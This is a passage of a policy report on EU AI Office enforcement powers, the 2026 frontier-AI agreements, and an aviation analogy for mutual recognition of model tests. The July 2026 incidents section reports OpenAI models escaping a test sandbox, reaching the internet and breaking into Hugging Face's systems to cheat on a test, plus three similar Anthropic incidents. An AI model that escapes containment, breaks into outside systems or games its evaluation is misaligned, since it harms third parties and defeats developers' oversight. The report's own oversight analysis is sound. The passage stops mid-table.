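For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to companies about these duties, in what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as still the Office's first choice. The Office may use formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient.

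The Commission's mildest formal step is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents the Act requires a company to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). The 60-member Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send such a request.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can run its own tests of the model after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It can test whether a company complies with the Act only if it has first found the company's written information insufficient. It can investigate a systemic risk without meeting that condition, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

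The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows officials to ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They can require at least as much access as the developer's own employees have, and can make the company switch off its logging so that it cannot see which tests they run. A company that refuses the AI Office faces a fine, whereas the testers of o1 in 2024 had to work with what OpenAI chose to give them.

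Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the article does not expressly require an evaluation before these stronger measures. The company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Most cases will probably end this way, because it spares both sides a long court case.

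The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory lose 15% of it. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and must consider the gravity and duration of the offence.

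Before the Commission fines a company, it shares its preliminary findings and gives the company at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. A contested case could easily continue after the company has stopped offering the model.

### Whether the Commission can test an unreleased model

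The AI Act does not expressly give the Commission the power to evaluate models before release, and parts of the text suggest that the Commission lacks it. But the day after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it could carry out such evaluations.

Article 92 refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". But Article 2 excludes from the Act any research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the current text. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or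 prototyping before they are placed on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes.

The Commission can reply that the Act clearly applies for some time before release, because a developer must notify it of models that are still in training. The law firm Freshfields explains that the preamble extends the duties on risk and security to a model's whole lifecycle. The Commission's guidelines start that lifecycle at the large pre-training run, in which the model learns from most of its data. But neither the preamble nor the guidelines can override the Act's articles.

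A cautious reading consistent with all of these texts is that once a model is on the EU market, the Commission can ask how the company assessed and secured it during development. Before then, the Commission can require the notification but has no clear right to test the model.

The Commission could make a better case for testing an upgrade to a model already on sale, because its guidelines, according to PPC Land, treat later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle. The Act exempts some models that a company uses only internally, but not models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). If an American developer built a model with systemic risk into a tool for its engineers in Dublin, the Act could treat the model as being on the market, even though no customer could buy it. The Act would probably not apply to the same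 tool in California.

Mythos 5 is a harder case because, after June, Anthropic offered it only to approved American organisations, so it was arguably not on the EU market. But Fable 5 was on that market, and the two share an underlying model. The Code treats versions with different safeguards as versions of the same model, so the Commission could have argued that its right to test Fable 5 extended to Mythos 5, the less restricted version. Access would have helped the AI Office to study the risks, but not ENISA, which wanted to use the model to find flaws in European systems, because Article 92 does not provide for that use.

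The new implementing regulation goes furthest towards control before release. In urgent cases, the Commission may order interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", based only on a provisional finding that the company has broken the Act. For example, the Commission could stop the launch of a model that plainly crossed the threshold if the developer had never notified the Commission of it.

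The power is still not a licensing system, and it could be challenged in court. The Act lets the Commission set detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for its proceedings, and a company could argue that this does not cover an order blocking a product. There is no public sign that the Commission has tried to block or test an unreleased model, so the courts have not had to rule on the question.

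### The incidents of July 2026

These limits mattered in July, when models did harm while developers were testing them. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a secure test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models did this to cheat on the test, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed three incidents in which its own models had reached outside systems during testing.

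European critics complained that Brussels had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog. OpenAI had signed the Code, which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A company could publish a blog post on the second day and report to the AI Office on the fifth and still meet that deadline. Incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did. The complaint therefore points more clearly to a weakness in the rules than to a violation of them, because five days is a long time when a model may have left a way back into another company's systems.

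It is also uncertain whether the Act itself required a report. Its definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law, but does not mention a break-in that causes none of these. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is voluntary.

Even if the AI Office's powers had already been in force, it would also have had a weak case over a model that no European customer had yet used, because of the exclusion for testing before release. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase suggests a planned trial, not an accidental escape. Stan describes Sol, one of the two OpenAI models, as the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, the exclusion would help OpenAI much less.

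### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information about three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August 2026, while the legal bulletin on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

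The Commission sent two sets of questions to different kinds of company. One set covered the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its vice president for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. These questions match some of the Code's main commitments, so companies that had kept good records should have been able to answer them.

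The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published a sufficiently detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the informal dialogues. The Office asked them for the summaries and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives that figure for all the requests, whereas Mondaq gives it for the copyright set alone. The figure is not evidence that the Office questioned 30 frontier developers about safety.

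The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but for general-purpose models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. The rule is less strict when the AI Office supervises a finished AI system. In that case, a company may decline to answer a simple request, though it can be liable for a misleading reply.

Mätzler saw the letters as a change from the very cooperative supervision of the first year. He noted that the Office now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code or found another way to comply. The certification company Nemko cautioned that a request for information is not a finding against anyone. By early December there was no public sign that the Commission had opened proceedings against a recipient, tested a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. Three months is short for an investigation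 of this kind, so the lack of public action is weak evidence of what the companies' answers contained.

### Whether the office is large enough

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July 2026. A report by the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The report recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

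Assuming that testing one model for the Code's four risks takes five people 20 working days per risk, each evaluation takes 400 working days. Thirty-six people who each work 210 days a year could therefore complete roughly 19 evaluations a year if they did nothing else. But they also have to read every Model Report, answer companies' questions and follow up incidents. If that left a quarter of their time for testing, they could complete four or five.

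The usual reply is that the AI Office can check a sample of the tests that developers run and pay for, without repeating every one. Tax authorities work in a similar way, and most companies do not know in advance whether an inspector will come. A company that hides a bad result also risks being reported by its own employees, since the Office now runs a secure channel for whistleblowers. Businesses that build products on a model can complain through a separate channel.

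The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel to carry out an evaluation without advertising the work, and it can keep a standing list of other outside experts. In August it announced that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, would be the AI Office's lead scientific adviser and support its work on testing.

But the panel had only recently held its first meeting, and most of its members presumably have other jobs. The Commission must also consider any contracts an expert has had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, though it could exclude some of the people who know frontier models best.

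The criticism is therefore right if the Office is supposed to check everything it receives. It is weaker if the aim is to make companies take their own assessments seriously, because a few thorough investigations might be enough for that. But more staff would not solve the timing problem, because even 160 officials could not review a new model before release if its report arrived on the day the model went on sale.

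### Whether computation is the right test

Better methods make the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations less reliable every year, because developers learn to produce the same ability from less computation. Suppose the requirement falls to a third each year. An ability that took 3 × 10^25 operations in 2025 would then take this much in 2027:

(3 × 10^25) / 3^2 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

The later model would be just as dangerous but would need only a third of the computation that triggers the presumption. Distillation widens this gap because the computation used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total.

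Defenders of the threshold point out that it is only a presumption. The duty to notify depends on whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", so a developer should notify the Commission of a model below the threshold if it knows the model matches the best ones. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model.

This answers the legal objection better than the practical one. A developer can measure its computation and will usually know when it has exceeded a threshold. But it has to judge whether its model matches the world's most advanced ones, and it has an interest in deciding that it does not. The Commission can correct the mistake only after it notices the model, which may be some time after release.

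The threshold also becomes too broad as computing gets cheaper, because more models far from the frontier cross it. The Code deals with this quite well by letting a developer skip the outside evaluators and the six-monthly updates if its new model is no more dangerous than an older one that qualifies as a safe reference. The developer still has to write a Model Report.

The problem is not yet serious for the leading American developers. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed 10^25 operations in 2023, and most flagship models since then have used more. The threshold is most likely to miss a small or distilled model from a less well-known company. The American benchmark avoids this problem, but it covers only one of the Code's four risks. The Commission could keep its threshold as an early warning and add a short set of public capability tests for models below it. The results would give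 the Scientific Panel firmer grounds for an alert.

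## Separate agreements and a rejected G7 testing group, September to December 2026

Three weeks after the AI Office sent its first information requests, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models, which went beyond anything in the AI Act. By early December the Commission, the White House and the French government had all signed new texts on frontier AI, but none carried both an American and a Commission signature.

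### Von der Leyen's call for pacing

Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier AI models in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, citing their disruptive potential. In this debate, pacing usually means slowing development enough for safeguards to keep up. She also pledged closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

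Only days earlier, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had also called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. They did so after Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly on 8 September that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. Their statements probably made it easier for a European politician to ask for the same thing without seeming hostile to American companies.

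The promised cooperation was the practical part of her proposal, because the Commission has little power over the pace of AI development. It can demand a risk assessment and act against a dangerous model on the EU market, but the AI Act does not limit how fast a company in California can train its next model. Britain is a sensible partner for the safety work because its AI Security Institute has tested American models. But neither Britain nor Canada can slow the American developers, so the pace would still depend on the companies or the US government.

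### The joint statement of September

Five days later von der Leyen signed a joint statement that Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had launched as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly in New York. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text, which makes three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
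- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

The Dutch government published the statement on 22 September. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission. The Finnish list has 22 people from 20 countries and the Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may explain the difference.

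The leaders' request to companies does not make clear what "mandatory" means, since companies cannot pass laws. It could mean that developers should commit to testing every model, or that governments should require it, as the EU already does. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the leaders also did not say where the capability thresholds should lie. Even with agreed thresholds, an international body could call a meeting in time only if somebody had tested the model and was willing to share the result, so it would depend on offices such as CAISI and the AI Office.

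The statement was milder than von der Leyen's speech because it did not ask anyone to slow down. Even so, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, Stanciuc noted. Italy is not on the list either, so Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign. Eight of the EU's 27 member states signed alongside von der Leyen.

The United States had already stated its objection in February, when Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told an AI summit in New Delhi that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Totally Rejects Global AI Governance*. He argued that "bureaucracies and centralised control" would hold the technology back and that policies focused on speculative risks protect established companies from competitors. On 19 September, Trump vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the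 AI industry.

But Washington was willing to discuss AI risks with at least one rival. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that on 20 September American and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for communicating about AI concerns. Such a channel would not create an institution that could later impose decisions on either government.

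Neither Britain nor France appears to have explained its absence, but both were pursuing their own projects. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and France was trying to set up a testing group in the G7. In November, Britain, France and Japan signed a declaration that cites the September statement with approval, so they probably had no major objection to its content.

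### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed in person, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI, and Elon Musk signed for xAI. The White House has since listed Musk's company as SpaceX.

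The Accord asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep the model from hacking other systems.
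2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a model escapes its test environment and reaches the internet, as OpenAI's did in July, the first layer should notice and stop it. If the alarm was broken, the internal team should have found the fault beforehand, and the outside auditor gives the company a second chance to find it. The board committee is there in case the engineers know about the problem but don't want to delay a launch.

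Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and having firms police themselves. The Accord creates no legal duty, although its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". It could also gain some force through state law, because California could fine a developer that added its new controls to the safety framework it must publish there and then ignored them.

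The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that for now there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Six auditors could therefore check six sets of controls in six different ways, and a customer or foreign regulator would struggle to compare the results.

### The deadlines of 3 December

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met members of the administration's AI task force. According to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026), by 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. It has until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same day.

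This order is slightly strange because an auditor could start work a month before the company has settled the standards to check, and the board committee might review compliance on the day those standards are due. Stan (2026) adds in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Four weeks is also a short time to find a good auditor. The EU's Code of Practice suggests that companies looking for outside evaluators hold a public call for 20 business days. A call opened on 3 December would close around New Year's Eve. Most of the six companies probably already had an auditor in mind.

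Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Stan also lists Kratsios and three vice chairs as attending the meeting, but names nobody from CAISI, the American office that European testers know best.

At the meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". European banks rely on encryption to protect payments, so their supervisors would have good reason to ask for the evidence behind that judgement.

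### How the Accord compares with the EU's duties

The EU can fine the same companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) drew this contrast with the US pact the day after the signing. The two arrangements also differ in other ways. The EU column combines the AI Act with its voluntary Code of Practice.

| | White House Accord | AI Act and Code of Practice |
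|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company, an auditor it hires and its board | The company, usually outside evaluators, and the AI Office if it chooses |
| What they check | Whether the company's controls work | The model's risks and the safeguards against them |
| When | During training and deployment, with no check tied to release | During development, before release and regularly afterwards |
| Who sees the result | The board committee | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
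| What happens on failure | The company should fix the fault | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or fine the company |

The second row matters most for pre-release review. An auditor under the Accord could truthfully report that a company's monitoring works as intended without checking whether its new model can help someone make a pathogen. The wording "auditor or evaluator" allows for tests of the model itself, and some companies may well order them, but the Accord does not require any.

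However, the Accord's first layer applies to models that break into other computers during training, while only their developer is using them. European law handles this danger poorly because the AI Act excludes most testing at that stage.

The Accord also includes Meta, which stayed out of the EU's Code, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which signed it.

### The group that France wanted

France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and began with modest aims for AI safety. After a meeting in Paris in May, its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, counted it as progress that the Americans had agreed the subject needed discussion, which they had not accepted at the start. Boursorama's *Protection des mineurs, IA et impact énergétique* (2026) reported that the ministers also promised to address AI's risks in a way that favoured innovation. At Evian in June, Macron announced that ministers would work out common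 standards for frontier models by September.

By then Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney had also proposed a body modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. G7 ministers discussed the idea on 22 September. Evan Solomon, the Canadian minister for AI, described a "technology stability council" that would assess models before release and make sure they were fit for their purpose, according to La Presse Canadienne's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026). If the council closely followed the Financial Stability Board's design, it could advise against a release but not stop one.

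At two ministerial meetings, in September and October, Le Hénanff tried to get the G7 countries to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. UA.News' *US did not support France’s initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026), citing a report by Politico Europe, says that the United States was not prepared to join the other six countries in a joint statement.

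France instead published a summary in its own name after the online meeting of 20 October, which American and EU representatives attended. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the ministers discussed how developers can identify and reduce risks at every stage, explicitly including before release, and that the summary calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents. The summary mentions a high-level group only as one option the ministers had been able to consider.

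According to the summary, the group was meant to coordinate the G7's existing work on AI security, especially in a serious, fast-moving incident affecting several fields. The digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries each have a G7 group that already deals with part of the subject.

Suppose a new model finds a flaw in widely used payment software on a Friday evening. The financial experts might learn of it from a bank and the cybersecurity agencies from the developer, but neither would be responsible for telling the other. A senior group could put them in touch that night.

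For the technical work, the summary pointed to existing bodies, including the OECD, standards organisations such as ISO and CEN-CENELEC, and the international measurement network to which CAISI and the AI Office belong. It also mentioned the reporting scheme for the Hiroshima code, which published answers from 31 organisations in October, up from 19 in its first round.

Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* was more positive, reporting that the ministers agreed to strengthen their cooperation and to consider common methods for assessing AI risks. Both accounts can be true, because a government can agree to consider common methods without promising to use them or to join a new group.

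### Why Washington declined

Le Hénanff told a French Senate hearing that the United States wanted to follow its own approach and had asked the others to wait for the results of its assessment. An anonymous White House official told Politico Europe that the French plan was a vaguely defined framework and that the administration was concerned about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed to the Super Intelligence Force as the American alternative, which brings government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe deployment of models.

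The complaint about vagueness was fair. Within a month, supporters had described three different bodies that a government might be joining: a council to judge models before release, a group to test models and share incident data, and a committee to coordinate officials in an emergency. The council would need early access to some of American companies' most closely guarded products, while the emergency committee might need little more than officials' contact details.

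The complaint about bureaucracy is less convincing. A group linking the four existing ones might have saved officials some work, and the summary left the technical tasks to existing bodies. The Super Intelligence Force also does a different job. It works with American companies, and its published arrangements with them do not require it to tell a French or German authority about an incident.

American policy on early access may have mattered as much as either complaint. The White House's short-lived request to make Britain's AI Security Institute wait had raised the question of whether foreign governments should get early access to models. A G7 group with a claim to unreleased models would have raised the same question for several more governments at once.

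The United States did accept a smaller project that month. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors agreed in Bangkok to simulate cyber attacks that use frontier AI and practise their response, according to The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. Some exercises may include large banks. The plan is easy to define and doesn't require a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

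### The French answer

Le Hénanff said that France would keep promoting the idea in Europe, with help from INESIA, its national institute for evaluating AI, and Inria, its public research institute for digital technology. Macron also took the idea to a wider group on 9 November, when he hosted a meeting, partly by video, that produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). The signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

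The Paris Declaration contains much of what France had wanted from the G7. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. They also plan a public repository that could hold testing tools and results. The US and the EU had promised their own public repository in the 2022 Joint Roadmap.

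Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities and known risks, and to building ways to shut models down, even during training. They commit more cautiously to outside testing, saying they will support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording lets a developer that already allows some outside testing carry on as before. The signatories agree only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

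Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. It also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

The US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting, according to the French statement reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign. The European Commission and Germany are not listed as signatories either, although both had supported the September statement. The Commission's absence matters more for testing than Germany's, because the Commission's AI Office is the only EU authority that can require a frontier developer to hand over a model for evaluation.

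OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed the EU's Code, the White House Accord and the Paris Declaration, and have promised some form of outside checking in all three. The US government and the European Commission have not signed a common text on such checking. CAISI and the AI Office still share the international measurement network, which the Paris Declaration names as a way to make evaluation methods and results more comparable.

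France said it would return to the G7 talks in December, the last month of its presidency. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will have the most influence over whether the testing group stays on the agenda. Burnham's planned agreement would go through the G20, which includes China and which Britain will chair in 2027.

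## What relying on each other's safety tests would require

American and European authorities already rely on each other's safety tests in aviation, which von der Leyen cited as an example at Evian. A Boeing jet needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) before European airlines can fly it, and an Airbus needs approval from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but neither agency repeats all of the other's work. Their arrangement is the best available guide to what mutual recognition of frontier model tests would involve.

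### How the aviation agreement works

The US and the EU signed an aviation safety agreement in June 2008, and it took effect on 1 May 2011, according to EASA's *EU - USA Bilateral Agreement* page. When Boeing designs an airliner, the FAA checks the design, the safety analyses and the test flights before certifying it. EASA then validates the FAA's work, deciding how much to recheck before issuing its own certificate. For an Airbus, the two agencies swap roles.

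The agreement does not oblige either side to adopt the other's rules, as the text in the FAA's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the European Community* makes clear. Instead, FAA engineers check a Boeing design against European requirements as well as American ones, and EASA gives their findings the same weight as its own. EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* sort approvals into three groups:

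- **Acceptance.** The FAA's approval counts in Europe without an application or a second certificate. Minor design changes and most repair designs go this way.
- **Streamlined validation.** EASA issues its own certificate but does no technical review.
- **Technical validation.** EASA examines selected parts of the design itself. Every new airliner needs this, as do major changes that use new technology.

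The agencies also check that they can still rely on each other. Each reviews a sample of the approvals the other has issued and can observe the other's internal audits. They must share accident information on request. Either side can act immediately on a safety problem but must tell the other within 15 days. If they cannot settle a dispute, either can stop accepting the disputed findings after giving 30 days' notice, but approvals already issued stay valid.

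### What the 737 MAX changed

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it from both in March 2017. EASA had concentrated on the changes it knew were important, such as the new engines and cockpit displays. It paid less attention to MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately presented MCAS to the agency as either new or critical. Boeing had also classified an unintended activation of MCAS as less severe than it should have, which allowed it to do a less rigorous analysis.

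Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, an automated flight-control system. Europe suspended 737 MAX flights on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did.

EASA then spent more than 20 months on its own review. It examined the whole flight control system and found that damage to one bundle of wires could also push the nose down, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. When its pilots simulated various failures, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, said the agency did its own flight tests and "did not rely on others", according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021). However, the pandemic limited access to Boeing's simulator, so EASA relied partly on other authorities'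 tests for one type of failure.

EASA let the aircraft return on 27 January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. Aviation Today (2021) reported that its conditions were nearly identical to the American ones, except that pilots could silence a false stall warning and could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. Nobody could have known beforehand that 20 months of work would lead to such small differences, and the FAA's word alone would probably not have reassured European passengers.

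Ky told the European Parliament that EASA had been getting steadily less involved in projects approved by the FAA, but had now stopped this trend. Reliance has since grown again where the risks are low. In October 2024 the agencies agreed on a lighter process for small aircraft of conventional design, which Daeschler (2024) set out in a letter to the FAA, *Low-risk Part 23-27 Aircraft*. For these aircraft, the validating agency reviews only the flight manual, the maintenance instructions, and noise and emissions data, and has two months to comment. Aircraft with electric engines still get a fuller review.

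### Whether frontier AI meets the same conditions

FAA engineers can check a Boeing against European requirements because EASA has written them in enough detail. The EU has set no comparable limits for frontier models, so CAISI could not tell the AI Office whether a model gives too much help with pathogens by European standards. The measurement network's joint exercises also showed that small choices in a test's design can change its result. The lack of a measurable standard is therefore a bigger obstacle than the difference between American and European law, which aviation regulators handle well.

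Both aviation agencies also have a legal duty to certify aircraft, and accepting each other's work spares them part of that task. Neither the US nor the EU certifies frontier models, so recognition could replace only a test. That test is voluntary in the United States, and if a developer declined it, the AI Office would have no result to recognise. US state law is moving a little closer to European law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies four measures that recur in state and international rules, including a safety framework for each developer.

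The federal category of covered frontier models matches the AI Act's poorly because its benchmark is secret while the Act's criteria are public, as the law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. EASA can observe the FAA's audits, but the NSA is unlikely to give the AI Office similar access because, as Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses, it is an intelligence agency and not a civilian regulator. Outsiders cannot tell how often the federal review takes place because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose who took part, CBS News noted.

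Aircraft also change more slowly than AI models. The agencies had nearly five years to examine the 737 MAX, whereas the American review of a frontier model lasts at most 30 days, and the developer can retrain the model afterwards. In June 2026 Anthropic replaced one of Fable 5's main safeguards in about two weeks. If the AI Office borrowed the aviation procedures, nearly every new frontier model would need technical validation, because nearly all can do something new. Outright acceptance would suit minor updates and smaller versions of existing models.

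The Code already works a little like this, since a developer can skip outside evaluators if its new model is about as safe as an older one. The AI Office could therefore give a model too little scrutiny if the developer wrongly classed it as similar to its predecessor. EASA made that mistake with MCAS on the 737 MAX because nobody had told it that the system was important.

Finally, the US and EU both export aircraft, so if the FAA treated Airbus unfairly, EASA could retaliate against Boeing. Frontier AI lacks this balance, because Americans would do most of the testing that the two sides relied on. Washington would gain mainly by sparing its companies a second set of tests, but because the US system is voluntary, it could offer European developers little in return.

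### The 1998 agreement on product testing

The US and the EU tried a much broader kind of mutual recognition in 1998. Their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition*, published by NIST, covers telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic interference, electrical safety, recreational boats, the manufacture of medicines, and medical devices. As in aviation, neither side accepted the other's standards, and the agreement says so explicitly. An approved American laboratory could test a radio against European rules, and vice versa.

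The agreement worked for telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic interference, where a laboratory measures a signal and compares it with a limit. It failed for electrical safety, partly because the American workplace safety regulator wanted to judge European laboratories by its own procedures. American exporters also had little to gain, because EU law already let manufacturers themselves declare most electrical products safe.

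The arrangement for medical devices failed more slowly, but it never came into normal use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was supposed to accept reports from European testing bodies once it had found their procedures equivalent, though its rule provided only that it "may normally endorse" them (FDA, 1998). The two sides first had to build confidence through training and joint work. The FDA's *Implementation Plan for the Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2000) was still a draft two years after the signing, and the FDA and its partners were writing their fourth progress report at the end of 2002. Clinica's *European industry fears the US is playing a cat and mouse game* reported suspicions that American regulators had agreed to include devices for strategic reasons.

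The part on medicines also stalled, but the two sides revived it in 2017. By then, FDA staff had watched European inspectorates audit one another. It took until July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed, for the FDA to recognise the inspectorates of every EU member state.

Testing frontier models today is more like testing medical devices than testing radios. A few results, such as the share of hacking challenges a model solves, are easy to compare. But whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability is a matter of judgement, and to rely on CAISI's judgement, the AI Office would need to know its staff and methods well.

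### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an American developer plans its first model above the EU threshold, to be trained with 4 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training takes about 47 days with the chips running at half their peak speed. The NSA finds that the model is a covered frontier model, and the developer agrees to the federal review. It gives the model to American trusted partners on 3 May 2027 and releases it to everyone in the US and the EU on 1 June.

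| Date in 2027 | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | | The developer settles its training plan and knows the model will cross the threshold |
| 18 January | | Last day to notify the Commission |
| 25 January to 13 March | Training | |
| 15 February | | Last day to finalise the safety framework |
| 3 April | Earliest start of government access | |
| 3 May | Trusted partners receive the model | |
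| 1 June | Public release | Public release, and Model Report due |
| 22 June | | Full report due if the developer qualifies for the extension |

The Commission learns of the model before training begins, but American officials get access to the model itself first. Their access could end 50 days before the AI Office receives the full report. The 30 days of American access contain 20 working days, which is the minimum suitable for most tests under the Code. If the developer gave access for only two weeks, the American tests would probably be too hurried to satisfy the AI Office.

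Adding a European partner could make the report due earlier. If a bank in Milan received the model on 3 May, the developer might have placed it on the EU market that day, because supplying a model free of charge can count. The report would then be due four weeks sooner. This gives developers a reason to exclude European companies from early access, even though Europeans asked in June 2026 to be included. The Commission could fix this by stating that limited access for defensive work does not count as placing a model on the market.

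By May the American side would have several results, of very different use to the AI Office:

| American result | Could the AI Office reuse it? |
|---|---|
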